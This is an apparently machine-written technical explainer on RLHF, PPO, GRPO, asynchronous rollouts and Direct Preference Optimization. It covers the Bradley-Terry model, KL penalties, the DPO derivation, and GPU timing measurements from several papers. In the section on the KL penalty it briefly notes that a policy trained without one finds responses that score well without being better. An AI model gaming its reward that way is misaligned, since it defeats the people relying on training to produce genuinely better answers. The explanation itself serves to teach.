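# Direct Preference Optimization, SteerLM and self-play fine-tuning: what each needs compared with RLHF

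## What RLHF does and the terms used here

Pretraining a large language model produces a base model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, because text often does. Turning it into an assistant takes further training on data from people. A team usually has some of this data and a limited number of GPUs (the processors that do the training), and has to choose a method. The standard choice has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer and then trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), SteerLM and self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) are attempts to get much of the same benefit with a simpler training setup.

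Christiano and colleagues introduced RLHF in 2017, for simulated robots and Atari games, so that researchers would not have to write a reward function by hand. The recipe that most later work on language models follows comes from OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant named InstructGPT. It has three stages:

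1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them. OpenAI had about 13,000 training prompts for this stage.
2. Reward modelling. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. This took 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm named Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model towards higher scores. This used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

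The InstructGPT results made RLHF famous in 2022. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. SFT of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day) and reinforcement learning took 60, both small amounts compared with the 3,640 OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. For a team that downloads a base model instead of pretraining one, the more relevant comparison is with SFT, and reinforcement learning took about twelve times as much computation.

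The survey *RLHF* (Sharma, Mehta and Raina, 2025) still describes the same three steps, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) still covers RLHF first and presents DPO as an improvement on it.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

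$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The response's probability is their product, 0.18, and its log-probability is −1.71 (using natural logarithms). RLHF, DPO, SteerLM and SPIN all calculate this log-probability and differ mainly in how they use it.

SFT does the simplest thing possible. Its loss, the number that training pushes down, is the negative log-probability of the human-written response, averaged over the data:

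$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

A model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing response in one pass through the network, but writing a new response takes one pass per token. This accounts for much of the difference in compute between the methods.

SFT is hard to skip because a base model without it is very unlikely to produce responses that follow instructions, so RLHF and DPO would have little to work with (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *NeMo-Aligner*). But the SFT loss doesn't distinguish better responses from worse ones, and treats every response in the data as something to imitate. The loss is also a rather poor guide to what people like. Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out demonstrations started rising after one pass through the data, the usual sign to stop, but continuing to sixteen passes improved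 both the reward model's scores and human ratings.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

In the second stage, people judge answers. This is often easier than writing expert ones, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out. Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

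To turn such pairs into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. If A has reward 2.0 and B has reward 1.0, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing. That looks like a technicality, but the derivation of DPO depends on it. (A generalisation for full rankings, the Plackett-Luce model, exists and sees far less use in practice, according to *Reinforcement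 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).)

The reward model is usually the SFT model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the labeller's actual choice:

$$L_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)\big]$$

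In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so a choice with a lower predicted probability changes the reward model more. The reward model can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model that large could be unstable.

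The reward model's scores can hardly be better than the human judgements behind them, which are noisy. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and most comparisons in the training data have a label from only one person. When the researchers divided the labellers into groups and trained separate reward models, these predicted the choices of labellers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. This is a respectable result, about as good as a second labeller would achieve, but it means that the training signal for the third stage conflicts with an individual labeller's judgement more than a quarter of the time.

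### The RLHF objective and the KL penalty

The third stage looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy writes. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the policy with the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from the end of SFT. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write a particular response, the logarithm of that ratio is 3.0. With β at 0.1, the penalty for that response is 0.3, which reduces a reward of 2.0 to 1.7. The KL divergence is the average of these log-ratios over the policy's own responses. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts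 Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses λ where most other papers use β.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only near the text it was trained on, which comes mostly from SFT models. Without the penalty, the policy will eventually find responses that score well without being better. It may also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Because β weighs distance against reward, the right value depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Shen and colleagues, for example, used a value of only 0.003 when they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO in 2024.

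Staying close to the reference model does not preserve all of its abilities. In the 2022 experiments, PPO training lowered performance on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Raising β cut the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on those two. Mixing some ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked better, though scores on both stayed below GPT-3's. Training this mixed version took 60 petaflop/s-days.

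Ordinary training cannot maximise this objective directly, because it relies on passing derivatives back through the network, and they cannot pass through the choice of a discrete token. PPO instead has the policy write a batch of responses, a phase called the rollout. The reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy in small steps to make the responses that scored better than expected more likely. The expected reward is estimated by the critic, a second model trained alongside the policy. A training run therefore uses four large models (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic), which is one reason PPO needs so many computing resources.

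### Offline and online training

PPO is an online method, meaning that the current policy keeps generating new responses to train on. An offline method, such as SFT, learns from a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. The terms refer only to where the responses come from. The human judgements are fixed even in PPO, because nobody judges responses during the third stage.

Online training exposes the mistakes the policy makes now, including new ones it has picked up during training. Offline training avoids the slow step of generating responses token by token, and a team can prepare and inspect all the data in advance, but the responses may come from a model that behaves quite differently from the one being trained. Training can also fall between the two. Ouyang and colleagues describe repeating the second and third stages with new human comparisons of the latest policy's answers, although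 most of their comparisons still came from the SFT models.

### What the three alternatives remove

DPO trains the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model, a critic or generating responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues derive its loss from the same objective as RLHF, reward minus β times KL, so DPO still needs the frozen reference model.

SPIN needs no reward model or critic. It also needs no human preference data, because it uses the human-written answer from the SFT set as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. It falls between offline and online training because the model generates a new batch of answers at the start of each round, but the batch stays fixed until the round ends.

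SteerLM removes the reinforcement learning stage and puts in its place another round of SFT, in which the prompt also states how good the response is on several qualities. It does not remove the scoring model. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, train an attribute prediction model whose role they compare to that of the reward model in RLHF. The difference is one of timing. The scorer labels the data before policy training begins, and the two models never have to share the GPUs. (In the full recipe the scorer runs once more, on answers from the newly trained policy, before a second round of training.)

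Each method therefore removes different requirements of RLHF. DPO still needs people, or another model, to compare answers, and SteerLM needs ratings to train its scorer. SPIN needs neither, but it needs human-written answers that are better than the model's own, because the model learns from the difference between them.

### Chat benchmarks

Researchers have mostly used three benchmarks to test whether these omissions reduce quality. MT-Bench consists of two-turn questions, and a strong language model grades the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model picks the tested model's answer over a fixed baseline model's on single-turn prompts. Arena Hard makes a similar comparison on harder prompts that users submitted to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models.

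In all three, a model does the judging. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on human labellers for their headline comparisons, but most of the later papers have used GPT-4 or a successor, which is quick and cheap but introduces biases. Judges tend to favour longer answers, which is why AlpacaEval now offers a win rate corrected for length. The order in which answers are presented can also affect the result, so Dong and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

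Their 2023 scores also suggest that GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the same answers higher when they appeared beside weaker ones. It graded pairs of answers to 80 questions, with ChatGPT 3.5 as the common opponent. ChatGPT 3.5 received 618 points in total when paired with a SteerLM model and 665 when paired with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that finished last. Repeated runs on identical answers differed by only about 0.2%, so chance does not explain the gap of nearly 8%. MT-Bench in its usual form avoids this effect because the judge sees one model's answers at a time, but the differences it has to detect are small. PPO training raised the score of the Llama 3 model of Shen and colleagues from 7.96 to 8.13, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

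## Why PPO training is expensive to run

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF repeats one PPO step many times. Each step starts from a batch of prompts and goes like this:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt, one token at a time.
2. The reward model reads each finished response and gives it a score.
3. The policy and the reference model compute the log-probability of every token in the responses. The difference between the two sets of numbers gives the KL penalty.
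4. The critic estimates, at each token, how much reward the response will end up with.
5. PPO updates the policy and the critic.

The first four items make up the rollout. The update depends on the advantage, which is the response's reward minus the reward the critic predicted. In the earlier example, the reward is 1.7 after the KL penalty. If the critic predicted 1.2, the advantage is 0.5 and the update makes the response's tokens more likely. A prediction of 2.5 would give an advantage of −0.8 and make them less likely. In practice, PPO computes a separate advantage for each token. The critic's update moves its predictions towards the rewards the responses received.

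PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. For each token it takes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the policy being updated and its probability under the policy that wrote it, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 20% more likely than when the policy wrote it. This makes training more stable, but it also means that a batch of responses is soon used up and the policy has to write another.

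| Model | Starts as | Job in each step | Trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | writes responses, computes log-probabilities | yes |
| Reference model | SFT model | computes log-probabilities for the KL penalty | no |
| Reward model | SFT model, then trained on preference pairs | scores finished responses | no |
| Critic | usually a copy of the reward model | estimates reward at each token | yes |

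The two trained models need much more memory than the two frozen ones, because training has to store gradients and the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights.

### Writing one token at a time

Generating the responses takes most of the time in PPO training, even though it involves less arithmetic than training on them. To produce one token, the GPU reads the model's weights from its memory, does one multiplication and one addition with each, then repeats this for the next token. A modern GPU could do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to read one weight, so its processors are mostly idle, and engineers call generation memory-bandwidth-bound. In training, the whole response already exists, so the GPU can use each weight it reads for thousands of tokens. Shen and colleagues also cite a smaller cause, the fixed delay in launching each of the many small GPU programs that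 make up a forward pass.

Generating many responses at once helps, since each reading of the weights then produces a token for every response, but GPU memory limits how many can run together. The GPU keeps a KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, for each unfinished response and reads it again for each new token. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes the low throughput of rollouts to this constant loading of weights and KV caches. Memory is tighter in reinforcement learning than in an ordinary chatbot service because the policy's gradients and optimiser states also take up GPU memory, as *NgramRL* (2026) points out.

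Responses also differ in length. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that in one rollout with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, half of the responses finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds. For most of the rollout, the GPUs were therefore reading all the weights to generate only a few responses.

### Timings from NeMo-Aligner

The most detailed public timings of PPO at large scale come from NeMo-Aligner, the open-source toolkit that Shen and colleagues built at NVIDIA. Their 2024 experiments ran a 70-billion-parameter policy on eight nodes and a critic of the same size on four. Each node had eight H100 GPUs, for a total of 96. The reference model shared the policy's GPUs, and the reward model shared the critic's. These two models are frozen, and each has the same architecture as the model it shares GPUs with. The toolkit can therefore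 keep their weights in CPU memory and swap them in when needed, so the four models take up roughly as much GPU memory as two.

The researchers repeated the run with Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model at the time, on 1,008 GPUs. Both runs used 128 responses per step.

| Part of the step | 70B, 96 GPUs | 405B, 1,008 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole step | 53.7 s | 164.6 s |
| Rollout | 45.2 s | 158.9 s |
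| – writing responses | 35.8 s | 140.1 s |
| – computing log-probabilities | 4.0 s | 17.2 s |
| – loading new weights into the generation engine | 3.1 s | 0.7 s |
| – waiting for the critic | 0.01 s | 0.3 s |
| Training | 8.5 s | 5.6 s |

With the 70B model, generating the responses took about nine times as long as computing log-probabilities for the finished text, and four times as long as training. Early responses averaged 351 tokens, so each of the policy's 64 GPUs generated about 20 tokens a second. The 405B model generated little more than one token a second per GPU. One step of the 405B model used 46 GPU-hours, 32 times as many as a step of the 70B model, although the larger model has less than six times the parameters and its responses were only 2.6 times as long. Most of the gap arises because the 405B model does not fit on one node, so each token has to pass through several nodes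 in turn.

These are the timings after a good deal of engineering. To find out what each optimisation contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time from the 70B setup:

- **A fast inference engine.** TensorRT-LLM is NVIDIA's software for running finished models. It uses GPU programs written for generation and fuses small ones together, which reduces the launch delays. When the researchers went back to generating with the code used for training, a step took 372.2 seconds, 6.93 times as long.
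- **Resharding.** A 70B model is too large to train on one node, so the toolkit splits each layer over the eight GPUs of a node and spreads successive layers over eight nodes. That is a poor arrangement for generation, because every token has to travel through all the nodes. Generation needs less memory, so before each rollout the toolkit rearranges the weights to split the model only within layers. Communication between nodes then no longer holds up each token. Without resharding, a step took 3.87 times as long.
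- **In-place weight updates.** TensorRT-LLM compiles a model before running it, and the policy's weights change at every step. The toolkit overwrites the weights inside the compiled engine, which takes about 3 seconds. Recompiling instead made a step 3.15 times as long.
- **Asynchronous requests.** The policy's GPUs send finished responses to the critic and the reward model, and continue generating without waiting for an answer. Without this, a step took 1.54 times as long.

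The fast engine uses extra memory because it holds its own copy of the weights. To make room, the toolkit discards intermediate results during training and recomputes them when needed. It also balances work between GPUs when some responses are shorter than others, but this made no meaningful difference with only 128 responses.

NVIDIA's ablations suggest that a straightforward implementation of PPO, written by a team that knows the algorithm but has no inference specialist, could easily be several times slower than the published figures. NVIDIA tested its own toolkit and compared it only with weaker versions of the same toolkit, so the results don't show how another library would have performed.

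Adding hardware helps only while there are enough responses to divide among the nodes. Doubling the nodes made the 70B run 1.80 times as fast, but 128 responses were too few for further nodes to help much. With 1,024 responses, going from 48 to 96 nodes cut generation time by more than half, from 71.7 to 29.9 seconds. The larger cluster had enough free memory for each worker to generate 16 responses at once instead of 8, which would explain the speedup if reading the weights is the bottleneck.

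### REINFORCE and GRPO drop the critic

PPO with four models was the standard comparator when DPO, SteerLM and SPIN appeared in 2023 and early 2024. Many teams now use something simpler. REINFORCE, a much older algorithm from 1992, changes the policy in the direction

$$\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

which raises the probability of a response if its reward r is above a baseline b and lowers it otherwise. The baseline makes the updates less noisy, and in PPO the critic supplies it. A cheaper baseline is available if the policy writes several responses to each prompt: the average reward of the other responses. This leave-one-out version of REINFORCE needs no critic.

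Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also compares responses within a group, and keeps PPO's probability ratio. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the advantage of response g in its group as

$$\hat{A}^{(g)} = \frac{r^{(g)} - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and the small constant ϵ prevents division by zero. If one response in four is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so GRPO gives up the critic's judgement of which part of the response went well.

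Training also wastes generation time when all the responses in a group earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero and the policy learns nothing from them. This happens whenever a problem is too easy or too hard for the current policy.

### Verifiable rewards replace the reward model

On some tasks a program can score the policy's output, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and DeepSeek-R1 did much to popularise it in 2025. The program can check more than correctness. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) multiplied the reward for each task by a factor that depended on whether the model reasoned in Cantonese and in Traditional Chinese script.

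Programs can't judge every task. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that human preference data is still necessary for tasks such as writing an engaging story, because no simple rule can verify the story's pace and creativity. Developers sometimes bring back a scoring model even for verifiable tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a separate judge model that reviews solutions that have passed the automatic checks and can veto them. Unlike a critic, this judge needs no training during the run.

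GRPO with a programmatic check needs only the policy and, if the developers keep the KL penalty, the reference model. DPO needs the same two models. Avoiding PPO's complicated four-model setup was a strong argument for DPO in 2023, but it is much weaker now where answers are verifiable. Unlike DPO, GRPO still has to generate responses throughout training.

In NVIDIA's 2024 timings, the critic and the reward model occupied four of the twelve nodes but delayed the policy by only a hundredth of a second per step. Removing both would have freed a third of the GPUs but barely shortened the step. RLVR for the Cantonese models used fewer than four models, yet it took 441 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1,256 for the 30-billion one, compared with 47 and 107 for SFT. These ratios of about nine and twelve depend on how long Cheng and colleagues trained at each stage, but they are close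 to the factor of twelve for InstructGPT in 2022, when PPO still used all four models.

### Generation still takes most of the time

*Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from direct measurements of GRPO, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs with a newer NVIDIA library. Writing responses took 133.6 of the 185.3 seconds in each step (72%) when training started from a reasoning model, and 100.0 of 151.2 seconds (66%) when it started from the base model, compared with 67% for the 70B PPO run in 2024.

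The rollout's share of each training step varies with the workload. Gholipour and colleagues collected earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%, the highest for long outputs. In their own tests, the rollout took 49% of the step with fairly short responses and 58% with longer reasoning. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four older GPUs. These studies do not all separate rollout from training in the same way, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

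The problem has persisted despite better software mainly because responses have become longer. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a hard problem can take 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens. The reasoning models in *Olmo 3* (2025) averaged over 10,000 tokens per response during training, about thirty times as many as NVIDIA's 70B model in 2024. For the 32-billion-parameter version, 20 nodes generated responses and 8 trained on them. For the 7-billion version, 7 nodes generated responses and 2 trained on them. Because those training nodes were idle much of the time, the developers estimate that generation used about 14 times as much computation as training. Reflection's run, for a model with about 500 billion parameters, had up to 8,576 GPUs for generation and 1,920 for training.

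Some runs instead use more GPUs for training than for generation. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) assigns 24 GPUs to training and 8 to generation in a system that trains an agent to use a desktop computer. The agent clicks through programs on 70 separate CPU machines, and the GPUs that generate its actions presumably have less to do while it waits for a window to open.

### Asynchronous rollouts

The PPO step described so far alternates between generating responses and training on them. The training GPUs wait for the slowest response, and the generation GPUs then wait for the updated policy. Asynchronous training runs both at once, but it needs a separate group of GPUs for each job. The *Miles v0.1* (2026) training system will not start a fully asynchronous run without separate groups.

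*INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes the simplest way to overlap generation and training. The initial policy generates a first batch. While the training GPUs use it to compute the next policy, the generation GPUs produce a second batch with the initial policy. From then on, every batch comes from a policy that is one update old. This makes online training slightly offline, and PPO's ratio ρ now has to correct for the difference between the policy that generated the batch and the one being trained.

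A single step of lag does little harm, but long responses can fall much further behind. The system in *Motif 3* (2026) discards any response more than one update old. It also pauses generation briefly after each update to load the new weights, then continues the half-written responses, so one response may contain text from several versions of the policy. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates lag that builds up while the policy writes a response from lag that builds up while the finished response waits for training. Filtering out stale responses gave better results on mathematics problems than unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of the gain in speed. In Reflection's run, the largest source of lag was that some responses in a group started or finished under older versions of the policy than others.

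Moving the weights between the two groups of GPUs also takes work. If the groups split the model up differently, the system has to export the new weights, convert them to the other layout and reload them, as *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

According to *Relax* (2026), AReaL, an asynchronous version of PPO from 2025, made training up to 2.77 times as fast. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports rollouts up to 6.2 times as fast in production at the Chinese company Meituan, for a model of about 500 billion parameters. Both numbers are best cases from the systems' developers, and a faster rollout does not speed up the whole training step by the same factor.

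Asynchronous training saves time mainly by reducing waiting, but the policy still has to generate just as many tokens. In a test by Iso and colleagues, 12 nodes generated responses and 4 did the training. The training nodes waited for responses during only 10.4 seconds of a 75.0-second step, though generation still occupied three quarters of the hardware.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens and the policy checks them all in one forward pass, so reading the weights once can yield more than one token. A rejection rule keeps the distribution of responses exactly the same, so the policy still learns from its own text. In the same study, speculative decoding reduced generation from 100.0 to 56.6 seconds in the ordinary run that started from the base model, and the whole step from 151.2 to 107.5 seconds. The speedup depends on a good draft model.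 With a simpler method that drafts by matching repeated phrases, generation took 140.2 seconds, longer than without speculative decoding. In the asynchronous run, speculative decoding cut the wait from 10.4 to 0.6 seconds and the step from 75.0 to 60.5 seconds.

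## How Direct Preference Optimization works

The RLHF objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, has an exact formula for the best policy. Part of that formula can't be computed for a language model, so RLHF uses PPO to search for the best policy instead. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. DPO can then train the policy on preference pairs with the loss that RLHF uses for its reward model, without computing the intractable part.

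### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

For a prompt x and a reward function r, the policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Each response's probability under the reference model is multiplied by a factor that increases with the response's reward. The partition function, Z(x), is the sum of these products over all possible responses. Dividing each product by Z(x) makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

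To check that this policy is the best one, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum when π equals π*.

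Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and β is 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Best policy | log(best policy / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Z is the sum of the fourth column, 2.79. The best policy moves probability from A to C, but because of the KL penalty it still writes A 18% of the time. If β were 0.1, it would write C 99.99% of the time.

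For a real model, Z(x) is out of reach. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>500</sup> different responses of 100 tokens, and Z(x) adds up all of them. Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula gives the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the table, the logarithm of Z is 1.03, so response C has a reward of 0.97 + 1.03 = 2. The unknown Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt and is the same for every response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels:

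$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here y<sub>w</sub> is the chosen response and y<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one. For C and B in the table, the difference is 0.97 − (−0.03) = 1, which equals the difference between their rewards.

This formula links the best policy directly to human choices. The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the policy in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, and adjust it until it predicts the labellers' choices as well as possible:

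$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with r replaced by β log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. Training the implicit reward also trains the policy, because both are the same network.

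Rafailov and colleagues interpret β log Z(x) as a value function of the reference policy, something like the baseline that PPO's critic has to learn. This term cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so DPO also needs no baseline.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes three other methods from about the same time that also aimed to avoid reinforcement learning. SLiC-HF, like DPO, pushes the log-probability of the chosen response above that of the rejected one, but it measures the gap against a fixed margin instead of a reference model and adds an SFT term to the loss. RRHF still uses a reward model to rank the responses.

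### When DPO and RLHF have the same solution

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy under some assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. (A version of the DPO loss for full rankings assumes the Plackett-Luce model instead.)
- The reference model gives every possible response a probability above zero, and β is positive. Language models meet this condition formally, although many of the probabilities are vanishingly small.
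- The policy is flexible enough to represent π*, and training actually finds it.
- The comparisons are numerous and varied enough to determine the rewards.

Given the first two, Rafailov and colleagues prove that using the implicit reward loses no generality. For any reward function, exactly one policy has an implicit reward equal to it, apart from an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding such an amount changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

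In practice, the third assumption is doubtful. If no available policy equals π*, RLHF still looks for the available policy with the highest reward minus KL penalty, while DPO looks for the one that best predicts the labels, and these can be different policies. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that this can create a strict performance gap between the two methods. The opposite problem occurs when the reward model can't represent people's true preferences, because RLHF then optimises a distorted reward even if the policy could represent π*. According to the paper, the policy is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size, because it has a harder function to learn.

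*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two methods optimise the same objective only under a further condition, which every pair in the data has to satisfy:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\,\frac{r^*(y_w) - r^*(y_l)}{\beta}$$

Here r* is the true reward, and the condition means that the RLHF solution is more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. Pairs with a long chosen response can easily violate it, since longer texts have lower probabilities. Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −60 for a long chosen response and −40 for a short rejected one, and the true rewards differ by 1 in favor of the chosen response. With β at 0.1, the RLHF solution narrows the gap in log-probability from 20 to 10, so it is still about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one.

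The theorem describes the ideal case and seems too strong for typical preference data. If many people compared these two responses, 73% would pick the chosen one, and the DPO loss would be lowest at the same gap of 10. But most pairs have only one label. The loss for a single label keeps falling as the policy moves further towards the chosen response, so it has no minimum at the RLHF solution. A separate reward model trained on single labels has the same weakness, but PPO then applies the KL penalty to whatever rewards that model has learned.

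### A worked example

Take one preference pair, with β at 0.1, some way into training:

| | Policy log-probability | Reference log-probability | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −50 | −48 | −2 | −0.2 |

The margin, the difference between the two implicit rewards, is 0.4. The predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response is therefore σ(0.4) = 0.599, and the loss is −log 0.599 = 0.513. At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every loss is 0.693, the negative logarithm of one half. The loss at the first step is a useful check on the software, because a different value usually means that the two models are not scoring the same text in the same way.

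The parameter β determines how far the policy has to move from the reference model. Predicting a 73% preference requires a margin of 1, which takes a log-ratio difference of 10 between the two responses when β is 0.1 and a difference of 2 when β is 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as it does in RLHF.

The loss depends only on the margin. If the policy's log-probabilities were −45 and −55, both responses would be less likely than under the reference model, but the margin would still be 0.4 and the loss 0.513. So the probability of the chosen response can fall during training, which causes some of DPO's best-known problems.

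### The gradient

The gradient tells the optimiser how to change the policy's weights:

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)}_{\text{weight}} \underbrace{\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)}_{\text{direction}}\Big]$$

where r̂<sub>w</sub> and r̂<sub>l</sub> are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. (The appendix of the 2023 paper prints the weight with its sign reversed. The version in the main text, given here, is correct.)

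Each DPO gradient step combines two updates. One raises the log-probability of the chosen response, as SFT on that response would, and the other lowers the log-probability of the rejected response.

The weight is the probability that the policy currently gives to the wrong answer. In the example it is σ(−0.4) = 0.401, down from 0.5 at the start. A pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of only 0.05 and hardly affects the update, while a pair with a margin of −3, which the policy ranks the wrong way round, has a weight of 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong.

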